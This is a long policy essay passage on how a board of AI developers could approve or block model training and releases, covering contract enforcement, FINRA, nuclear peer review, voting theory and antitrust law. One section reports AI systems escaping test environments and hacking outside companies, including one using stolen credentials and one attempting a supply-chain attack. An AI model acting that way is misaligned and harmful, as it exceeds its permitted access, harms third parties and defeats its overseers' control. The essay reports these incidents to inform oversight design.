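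The developers could instead agree in advance on a sum for a developer to pay, such as $500 million for each unapproved release. Courts enforce such a clause if the sum is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to measure, but not if it is a punishment. A judge could also order the developer to withdraw the model. That would be more useful than money, but the judge could refuse or may take weeks to decide, and no order can bring back published weights.

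A developer might also resign from the agreement the day after losing a vote. The contract could require a year's notice and continue to cover any model whose training began while the developer was a member. Those terms would make leaving harder but also make developers more reluctant to join.

Members that stay can try to change the rules. If two thirds of them can amend the contract, and most expect their next model to fail a test, they can legally make the test easier. The swaps industry moved rule changes to a separate committee. An AI contract could similarly require the independent members' consent before anyone weakens a safety standard.

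Company law also limits how far a vote can bind developers. Many large American developers are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders that they can't sign away. In *Paramount v. QVC* (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a contract is unenforceable to the extent that it requires directors to violate those duties. But that case concerned a takeover, and Delaware courts routinely enforce commercial contracts that restrict what a company may do, such as exclusive licences and loan conditions. A promise to accept the shared board's refusals would therefore probably be valid.

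The greater danger is that directors break the contract and pay the damages because the release is worth more. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. This makes it easier for them to justify obeying a costly refusal by the shared board, but it doesn't force them to obey.

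An association can avoid having to prove its losses in court by writing sanctions into its bylaws, such as suspension, loss of votes or expulsion. In 1791, New York securities traders agreed on fourteen rules and barred anyone who broke them from future deals with the others, according to *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The threat was serious because traders need other people to trade with. A frontier developer can sell its models without help from its rivals, so expelling it would achieve little unless outsiders cared about its membership, as browser makers care whether certificate issuers follow their industry's rules.

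### How the nuclear industry made peer review matter

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The institute can't fine an operator or close a plant. It sends teams, which include staff from other operators, to inspect each plant's equipment and working practices about every two years. It then scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5, and chief executives hear the scores at a private meeting with their peers.

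An operator that ignored a bad score would have to deal with its insurer and regulator as well as its peers. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to the institute and considers their scores when setting premiums. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can see the institute's findings and has the legal power to shut down a plant.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the regulator mattered. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how the institute criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its recovery plan was inadequate and that the trouble started with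 senior management. The company's two most senior executives left in early 1988.

The institute's separate contribution is hard to judge because the commission was tightening its own supervision over the same years. At Peach Bottom, peer review identified the problem early but had its greatest effect after the plant was shut down, when the owner needed permission to restart it.

Nuclear operators also had an unusual reason to cooperate. They feared that an accident at one plant would turn the public against all of them, which is what Rees's title refers to. AI developers may share that fear to some extent. But most power companies in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so they could show their mistakes to an engineer from another company without losing customers to it. AI developers compete directly, and the largest may be rich enough to do without an insurer, so an AI board would probably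 need a regulator's support even more than the institute did.

### A private body with legal power

FINRA, the model for several AI proposals, is a private body, but since 1983 federal law has required almost every firm that trades securities in the United States to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. A firm that FINRA expels can't legally carry on its business.

A firm that loses a FINRA case must pay the fine or stop the conduct, and it risks expulsion if it refuses. It can usually appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which examines the case afresh, and finally to a federal appeals court. FINRA also needs the SEC's approval to change its rules, and the SEC can rewrite them itself.

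The *Alpine* case tested how far a private body's power can go. Alpine Securities, a broker in financial trouble, had replaced a $100 annual account fee with a $5,000 monthly fee. A FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion and told it to compensate customers and stop charging fees the panel considered unreasonable. Alpine appealed, which suspended the expulsion but not the fee order. It also sued FINRA in federal court, arguing that FINRA was unconstitutional. While that lawsuit was pending, FINRA accused Alpine of breaking the fee order more than 35,000 times and collecting over $4 million, and began a fast-track case to expel it. This second expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it, so Alpine asked the court to halt the fast-track case.

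In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for Alpine to request a review had passed. The court relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may give a private organisation a regulatory role only if a government agency can approve, reject or change the organisation's decisions. The SEC could have reviewed the expulsion afterwards, but by then Alpine would probably have gone out of business.

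FINRA answered that the SEC could suspend an expulsion during the review. The judges replied that a suspension isn't automatic, that the SEC can take weeks or months to decide on one, and that granting one doesn't settle whether the expulsion was right. FINRA's lawyer also said that Alpine could reopen if it won, which the judges thought unrealistic for a firm with no other income.

The ruling was preliminary and applied only to fast-track expulsions. FINRA can still impose fines and most other sanctions before the SEC reviews them, because those can be reversed later. One of the three judges wanted to stop the whole proceeding against Alpine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 June 2025. On the same day, FINRA proposed a rule change to protect its enforcement actions from constitutional challenge, according to Carlton Fields' *FINRA Raises Curtain on Limits to Membership Expulsion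 and Denial*.

If Congress made a private AI board's approval a condition of sale, an agency would have to be able to overrule the board. *Alpine* doesn't settle whether the agency would have to review a refusal before it took effect. A large developer could keep selling its older models while it waited, so a refusal would hurt it less than expulsion would have hurt Alpine. A start-up with a single model might have a stronger case for prior review.

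It is harder to decide when an order to withdraw a model already on sale should take effect. If the order has to wait for review, people can keep using a dangerous model, but if it takes effect immediately, a mistaken order could ruin a small company. Congress could let the board recommend a temporary withdrawal and have the agency issue the order within two days. The D.C. Circuit noted that the SEC could have acted directly against Alpine in a similar way if the public needed protection.

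### When will an outvoted developer comply?

Without a regulator, members obey a vote only if obeying is worth it to them. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) builds a theory on this idea for international organisations, whose members usually can't force each other to do anything. In the model, a group votes repeatedly on joint projects, such as a common tariff, that work only if every member takes part. Each project gives every member a benefit B, but costs some members less than B and others more. Each member knows its own cost but not the others'.

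An outvoted member has a high cost, θ, and would save θ − B by refusing to take part. But its refusal would end cooperation, so it would lose what it expected to gain from later votes. It therefore complies only if

θ − B ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × U.

U is what a member expects to gain on average from each vote. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the next vote matters compared with the current one. It is higher if members are patient, vote often and expect the organisation to last.

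Suppose nine developers vote on a series of common safety rules. Each rule brings every developer public trust worth $10 million. Complying costs a developer $5 million if the rule suits its systems and $19 million if it doesn't, and each developer has an 80% chance of the lower cost. The developers gain the most overall if they adopt a rule when at least six vote for it. Each developer then gains an average of $2.3 million per vote, but an outvoted developer could avoid a net loss of $9 million by refusing to comply. If refusing would end the agreement, an outvoted developer gains from complying only if δ, the value it places today on a dollar gained at the next vote, is at least 0.79.

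Raising the threshold to eight votes would leave fewer members outvoted, but it would also raise the required δ to 0.84. The one developer that might lose would still save $9 million by refusing. The group would also adopt fewer useful rules, so each developer would expect only $1.7 million per vote and would have less reason to stay on good terms with the others. Unanimity removes the problem because nobody is outvoted, but the average gain falls to $0.7 million.

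Maggi and Morelli prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. If members value the future enough, they should use whichever majority rule would be best with perfect enforcement. Otherwise they should require unanimity, because no rule in between is ever best. This reason for unanimity doesn't depend on whether members judge an AI model correctly.

In the model, majority rule is also easier to sustain when members tend to want the same things, because they then benefit more from cooperating. When an organisation handles both minor and major questions, it can do best by deciding the minor ones by majority and requiring unanimity on the major ones, because an outvoted member has more to gain by refusing to comply on a major question. A voluntary AI board might therefore get all its members to follow a 6–3 vote on the format of incident reports, but have much more trouble enforcing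 a 6–3 vote to stop a release.

Suppose the board tells a developer to stop a release that would earn it an extra $2 billion. Membership in good standing is worth $100 million a quarter to the developer, and there is a 5% chance each quarter that the board will collapse. If the developer doesn't otherwise discount the future, its discount factor δ is 0.95 and its future membership is worth $1.9 billion, slightly less than the release. If the chance of collapse doubles to 10%, future membership is worth only $900 million. Doubts about whether the board will last can therefore make its collapse more likely, since they give each developer more reason to break the rules first.

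Under unanimity, the refusal would stand only if the applicant agreed to it. Almost any charter would make the applicant abstain, but the applicant could still ignore the result. In the second example, the other members would need a penalty of at least $1.1 billion to make it comply, or they could pay it to wait. Maggi and Morelli find that payments to outvoted members make majority rule easier to sustain, but members may then vote no just to collect the money, or later refuse to pay. If members care little enough about the future, unanimity is still the best they can do.

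Maggi and Morelli assume that all members are alike before each vote and equally likely to be outvoted, which fits AI badly. The developer with the most capable model is likely to face the hardest safety questions and to lose the most from a refusal, so it would have more reason to leave than the average member. Its departure would also damage the board the most.

### Pausing together

A developer loses less by stopping if its competitors stop as well. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, builds on this by proposing that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, which pause related work too. They resume only after somebody has analysed the danger and they have met agreed safety thresholds.

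Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under pressure from the public.
- Developers agree with each other to pause under certain conditions.
- Developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

The shared auditor would stop a developer from hiding a failed test from its competitors, which it could do under the simpler agreement. But the auditor couldn't make a developer pause. That would still depend on the contract, with the limits that contracts have.

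A joint pause also gives more developers a reason to break the rules than a pause that binds only the applicant. Eight others would lose money because of a model that isn't theirs, and any of them could gain a lead by secretly continuing. A joint pause would work best if it were short and covered only work that raised the same danger. It would also have to include the main competitors, because a company's willingness to pause can depend on how far ahead it is, as it does in Anthropic's revised policy.

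### A voluntary body or a statute?

Amodei used to favor lighter regulation. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it wasn't clear how AI's dangers would appear or how to test for them, so detailed laws might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough to justify mandatory testing and a public power to block a release.

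He would limit that power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. The suspicion is fair, because leading companies can often afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals. But the proposal would apply only to models above a computing-power threshold, which would spare most small developers. A rule could also benefit Anthropic and still be good for everyone else.

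The White House prefers to let companies supervise themselves. Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he saw after the accord's signing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. He sees fast development as the way to stay ahead of China. Other arguments for a voluntary body are that companies can start one immediately and revise its tests as quickly as their models change, and that a government can't abuse a blocking power it doesn't have. Altman welcomes federal standards but has said OpenAI needn't wait for legislation to address safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

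David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, disagrees with the White House. He told the Associated Press that self-policing "is no substitute for hard law" and leaves companies a lot of freedom, while new generations of models arrive only weeks apart. That speed is also a problem for Congress, which can take years to pass a law. A statute could address this by specifying who has the power to stop a release and letting an agency update the tests.

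Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, says that self-regulation has consistently failed. She adds that the companies' voluntary commitments under President Biden at least included specific guidelines for testing and transparency, which the accord lacks. The nuclear operators' institute is a partial counterexample to her claim about self-regulation, but a regulator that could close plants backed it.

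The government hasn't relied entirely on voluntary measures either. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The White House responded that notifying the authorities and fixing the problem was "not optional", according to the Los Angeles Times. Export controls had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. The government can therefore sometimes stop a release, but it has no published safety standard or agreed procedure for doing so. A statute could supply both and give developers a right of appeal.

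The case for a statute is stronger if the board's job is to block dangerous models. Until one is passed, developers could sign a contract with a large deposit, a year's notice and independent control over amendments. Such a contract might enforce a short delay, but it probably wouldn't stop a release worth billions.

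## Does competition law allow rivals to vote on each other's models?

A contract that lets developers hold back each other's models is an agreement among competitors to keep products off the market. Such agreements are suspect under competition law because customers usually lose when rivals agree to compete less. If nine developers promised not to release a better model before spring, their customers would go on paying for the old ones, and no developer would have to worry about another getting ahead. The customers would lose just as much if the developers' motive were fear of biological weapons.

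### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It covers only agreements between separate businesses. Anthropic could delay its next flagship model on its own without breaking section 1, but the same delay might be illegal if Anthropic agreed on it with OpenAI. The Justice Department can prosecute violations as crimes, and customers or competitors who win a private lawsuit receive three times their losses.

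Courts forbid only unreasonable restraints of trade, and they identify them in two ways. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to the September proposals for a slowdown, explains that some kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without examining their effects. These include price fixing and agreements among competitors to restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would bring the same benefits.

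The choice between these methods would probably decide a case about AI. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint promise to slow down as a restriction of output. The firm thinks an agreement to invest together in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would look very different.

An approval board falls somewhere between an output quota and a product-certification body. If its charter allowed only one new frontier model a quarter, a court could easily treat that limit as a quota. If the charter required every model to pass a published test, the board would look more like a certification body, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason.

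### Why safety is a weak defence

Good intentions are a weaker defense under competition law than developers might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the government challenged a code of ethics that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public.

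The Court didn't ask whether this was true. It held that defendants may argue that a restraint helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the act. Anyone who thinks an industry is too dangerous for competition has to persuade Congress.

The usual case for a joint AI slowdown is that competition pushes developers to release models too early, which is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument. A board would do better to show that its approval helps the market work. For example, a hospital that can't test models itself might buy from an unfamiliar start-up if a trusted board had approved the product. But the best reason for having a board is to prevent harms such as an epidemic, and a court may give that reason little weight because most of the people who benefit aren't the developer's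 customers.

Lawyers disagree about how far the 1978 ruling reaches. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of unnamed competition experts about agreements to slow AI for safety reasons. One thought the ruling arguably stops agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition. Another thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

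Enforcing the board's decisions could create more legal risk than the vote itself. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer complained that the American Gas Association had refused its burner a seal of approval after tests that competitors influenced, and that gas companies had then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court held that the complaint described a per se illegal boycott. Later rulings have made courts slower to condemn boycotts automatically, but a charter that asked cloud providers not to host unapproved models would closely resemble the boycott in that complaint. Customers who decided separately to buy only approved models would face less legal risk.

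### How steel companies packed a standards meeting

The most instructive case on voting rules is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). It concerned the National Electrical Code, wiring rules written by a private body, the National Fire Protection Association. Many state and local governments adopt the code as law, and insurers, inspectors and contractors also rely on it.

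In 1980 the code permitted steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Indian Head made plastic conduit and asked the association to permit that too. Plastic was easier to bend, cheaper to install and less likely to cause short circuits, but there were scientific grounds to fear that it might burn and give off toxic fumes during a fire in a tall building. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed only a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting.

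Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, planned with other steel companies and their sales agents to win that vote. They recruited 230 new members. Allied Tube brought in 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. The steel group spent more than $100,000 on fees and travel. At the meeting, its leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. Few of the recruits had the technical papers, and none of them spoke.

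The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board of directors rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel group had got round the rules without breaking them.

If all 230 recruits voted no, the other members had favoured plastic by 390 to 164, or 70%. A higher approval threshold would have made the plot easier. Under simple majority rule, the steel group needed 226 recruits to force a tie and defeat the proposal, but it would have needed only 32 if approval had required two thirds of the votes.

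Indian Head sued under section 1. A jury judged the scheme under the rule of reason and awarded $3.8 million in damages, before tripling. Allied Tube argued that it was immune because American competition law doesn't punish companies for lobbying the government, and influencing the code was the most effective way to influence the laws that copied it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument seven to two, because the association had no official authority and its members included companies with a financial interest in restricting competition.

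That reasoning applies to the Hassabis plan, whose first stage is voluntary. A developer that voted during that stage to exclude a competitor's model couldn't rely on the protection for lobbying, even if everyone expected the tests to become law. The developer could still lobby Congress directly.

To be defensible under the ruling, a private standards process needs safeguards that prevent members with an economic interest from biasing the result, though the ruling doesn't prescribe a quorum or a threshold. Following the association's own rules is no defence if those rules lack such safeguards. The steel companies could have argued against plastic as forcefully as they liked, provided they didn't fill the meeting with voters who shared their interest.

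A developer couldn't pack an AI board with new members if the board had nine fixed seats, but it could still try to choose who fills them. A charter should therefore fix the list of voters before an application arrives and treat a developer, its subsidiaries and its large investors as one interest. It should also require voters to read the evidence before voting and to record their reasons. A board with open membership, like the fire association, would need a waiting period before new members could vote.

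### Protections and their limits

Both a standards body and its members can be liable. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after committee volunteers, one of them from a leading manufacturer, used its name to suggest that a competitor's boiler part was unsafe. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 reduced this risk. Courts must judge a qualifying body's standards work under the rule of reason, and a body that has notified the antitrust agencies pays only actual damages instead of triple damages.

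The 2004 law also covers testing products against a standard, which could help a board that evaluates models, but it protects the standards organisation, not the companies taking part. The law applies to voluntary standards from bodies with open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal, and a binding refusal probably isn't a voluntary standard.

A business review letter is quicker to get than a new law. Companies describe their plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The department can change its mind, and the letter doesn't stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted wanted some kind of agency guidance and opposed a formal exemption. The experts were anonymous and the Chamber, a business lobby, chose them, so this is only modest evidence of what competition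 lawyers think.

Companies currently have little general guidance on collaborating with competitors. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on such collaboration in December 2024. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, but had not issued one when the article appeared, after the comment period closed in May.

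The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, including against private lawsuits. It lets the president's officials sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies for national defence, which the act defines broadly. The attorney general must first find that no less restrictive arrangement would achieve the purpose, and the government supervises the companies' meetings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A similar agreement might cover shared defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks. Using the act to delay AI models would be much more controversial and would need the president's support, which Trump doesn't appear willing to give.

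Congress could also write a new exemption. Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Adam Schiff (Democrat) have proposed a narrow one, which would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract information from their models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to stop competition law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks.

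Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It is unclear what happened to the exemption afterwards. Even if it passed, permission to share information about a threat wouldn't clearly let companies vote to block a competitor's model.

The new Congress may not be generous either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to advance most bills. Incoming committee leaders have also promised to investigate AI companies.

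An American exemption wouldn't protect a board whose decisions affect European customers. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but its third paragraph allows those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only indispensable restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. The companies have to judge for themselves whether they qualify, and prove it if someone challenges them.

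A board would struggle to meet the requirement that restrictions be indispensable if it could achieve the same safety by publishing test results. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines generally accept standards that anyone can help write and nobody has to follow, but a binding veto doesn't fit that description. The guidelines are more flexible than American law in one respect, because they count some of an environmental agreement's benefits to the wider public if the people who benefit are largely the same as the product's consumers. Developers could argue that AI safety deserves similar treatment, but the guidelines don't guarantee it.

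In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing to limit technical progress. They and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI board would have the opposite aim, but the case shows that rivals who agree on how good a safeguard needs to be could settle on a weak test and then stop improving.

### The 2026 dispute

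Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support", as quoted by Holland & Knight. He suggested that the government could mediate or waive competition rules, and said he wanted a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety.

OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said three days later that the company saw no need for a waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety. He compared this to airlines, which help each other on safety. The comparison works for exchanging reports of faults but not for an approval board, because airlines don't vote on whether a competitor may fly a new aircraft.

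Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. This doesn't contradict Lehane, because sharing safety information and agreeing to delay products carry very different legal risks.

According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the combination would protect established companies from challengers. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and said that the president would set AI policy, so his remarks don't commit the FTC to bringing a case. The Justice Department appears to have said little in public about a joint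 slowdown, beyond its part in the inquiry into new guidelines.

Several competition experts thought a waiver wasn't needed to prevent catastrophes. They pointed to an earlier statement by the two agencies that companies may share information about cybersecurity. That statement is a good argument for letting developers warn each other about a stolen model or a new method of attack, but it doesn't cover votes on releases.

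Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

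Much of the complaint's evidence is public. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that it includes Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that praising an essay amounts to an agreement, since courts require more than companies behaving alike. Plaintiffs challenging an approval board wouldn't have that difficulty, because its charter would be a written agreement and its minutes would show who had voted to delay which product.

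### Do safety rules shut out smaller developers?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening the public to get rules that would suit the company. He said the resulting state laws were damaging start-ups. Aidan Gomez of Cohere made a related complaint about the September proposals, arguing that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write the rules under a waiver.

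A fixed application cost is proportionally larger for a smaller training run. If an application to the board costs $10 million to prepare, it adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion run but 10% to a $100 million one. Rules can also favour the methods that large laboratories already use. aicentral points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it.

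Amodei replied in 2025 that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He noted that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act in the House has a similar limit and covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, says that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas the argument over AI is public.

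These replies deal well with start-ups that build products on other companies' models, but they are less convincing for a company that wants to train its own frontier model. An exemption protects that company while it is small and ends when it becomes a serious competitor, which is when the established developers have most to gain from delaying it. Tabarrok's point also does little to ease concerns about a board whose members discuss confidential test results in private.

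Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against a board run by developers than against safety rules in general. Much of the disadvantage to challengers disappears if they pay fees in proportion to their revenue and can meet the standard by any method that works.

### Writing a charter that could survive a lawsuit

The safest arrangement is for a public authority to make the final decision. Developers could then recommend a refusal, which would count as lobbying because a valid government decision isn't a private agreement. Courts have also allowed some securities industry self-regulation that would otherwise break competition law, because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A private AI board modelled on FINRA would lack that protection until a law gave it a similar supervisor.

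Without such a law, competition law adds a reason to leave votes on individual models to independent members. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied North Carolina's dental board the immunity that states normally have, because practising dentists, who held six of its eight seats, controlled it and the state didn't actively supervise them. The board had told people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. Independent voters wouldn't take an AI board outside section 1, since the developers would still have agreed to obey it, but they would make it harder to argue that a refusal served a competitor.

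The board should publish its criteria before anyone applies, and a developer should be able to meet them as soon as its safeguards are ready. A requirement that a model resist specified attacks is easier to defend than a ban on releases before June. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests would be legally risky as a private agreement, though Congress could impose it. Coordinated pausing raises the same problem, because companies would stop work on models that haven't failed a test.

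Applications will contain information useful to competitors, such as launch dates, training methods and planned computing power. Only independent members and their staff should see it. If they need a rival's engineer to explain a result, they can describe the technical question without revealing the applicant or its schedule. They can also warn every developer about a new attack or a failed safeguard without sharing the commercial details.

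A refused applicant also needs an appeal to people who took no part in the first decision. These people should be able to examine the evidence and overturn a biased refusal even if the board followed every procedure. The fire association's directors failed to do this for Indian Head. The appeal needs a short deadline, since a developer that wins after a year may already have lost its customers. If the alleged danger is serious, the model should stay unreleased during the appeal.

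## Which rules suit training runs, and which suit releases?

A charter that could survive a lawsuit must still specify which steps need the board's approval. Hassabis's plan covers only releases. Amodei wants the authorities to be able to block training and internal use too, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). There are at least five points at which a board could step in. The board usually has better evidence at each later point, but mistakes become harder to undo.

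| Approval point | Evidence available | Main cost of delay | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large run | The plan, the developer's security, tests of earlier models | Idle computers, a later model | Yes, by stopping the run |
| Continuing the run | Tests of partly trained versions, records of what they did | Idle computers | Mostly, unless the model has already reached outside systems |
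| Using the model internally | Tests of the finished model | Slower research | Partly: it can withdraw the model, but not everything the model helped to build |
| Releasing it through a service | The same tests, plus a record of internal use | Lost sales, lost benefits to users | Mostly: it can switch the model off, but can't reverse harm already done |
| Publishing the weights | All of the above, plus tests of modified copies | People who need their own copy have to wait | No |

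The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model at short notice. Nobody can recall published weights, and tests of the original model may be a poor guide to the modified versions people later make. In October AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, assessed open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", the further training that anyone with the weights can do.

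### Release is too late for some dangers

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the leading developers disclosed break-ins by their own AI systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several. In July OpenAI said its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the company's servers. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In August Meta blamed a misconfigured security test for letting its Muse model reach the internet, where it hacked another company. In September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May.

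At least one incident happened during training, when an OpenAI agent gained access to a public chatbot while working on a task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

A board that voted only on releases would have had no say over these tests or the training task. It would also have no say over models that developers never release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists three ways such a model can do harm: employees can misuse it, outsiders can steal it, and it can take harmful actions by itself.

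But an earlier vote might not have prevented the break-ins either. Board members reading an application are unlikely to notice a misconfigured network. Outside testers can also lose control of a model. AISI has investigated an incident of its own, in which Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people install).

The tests that give an approval board evidence can themselves be dangerous. The board could address this by approving test facilities instead of individual tests. Before a developer or outside evaluator could run capable agents in a facility, a separate team would have to try to break out of it. Developers would object to the expense, but a facility would need to repeat this check only after major changes.

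### What stopping a run achieves

OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after discovering that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). Altman and Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the company's September pause, for safety and security work, came "at a real competitive cost", but they don't give a figure. The pauses show that a large run can be stopped partway. A developer can save a copy of a partly trained model and continue from it later, so a board that approves a run can change its mind.

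Anthropic postponed a training run before it began. According to UA.News, it has been using the time to move staff from capabilities to safety work and to isolate the computers that train sensitive models, and it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Doing this before the run makes sense because the run will create weights worth stealing.

The delay probably does much less to slow AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that postponing pre-training by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since other research continues. In the same forecasting model, waiting before using new models for AI research has a larger effect. If developers always waited 14 days, as Anthropic is now doing experimentally, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. The 60 to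 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months.

These are rough forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a group that wants a much longer slowdown, and Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is somewhat too low. The direction of the comparison still seems right. A vote on starting a run is useful for checking security, but a board that wants to slow AI research needs a say over internal use.

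A board could also confirm that a pause had happened. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when pre-training begins. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. If each run needed approval before it started, the application would record the planned date and the board's inspectors could check the real one.

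### Eight voters and three rules

On the earlier board of four developers and five independent members, a developer that applies to release a model stands aside, leaving three rivals and five independents to vote. The charter might require a simple majority of those eight (five votes) or unanimity. A two-part rule could require two thirds of all votes (six) and a majority of the independents.

| Situation | With the rivals voting | With only independents voting |
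|---|---|---|
| Five independents approve, three rivals object | Passes by simple majority only | Passes under all three rules |
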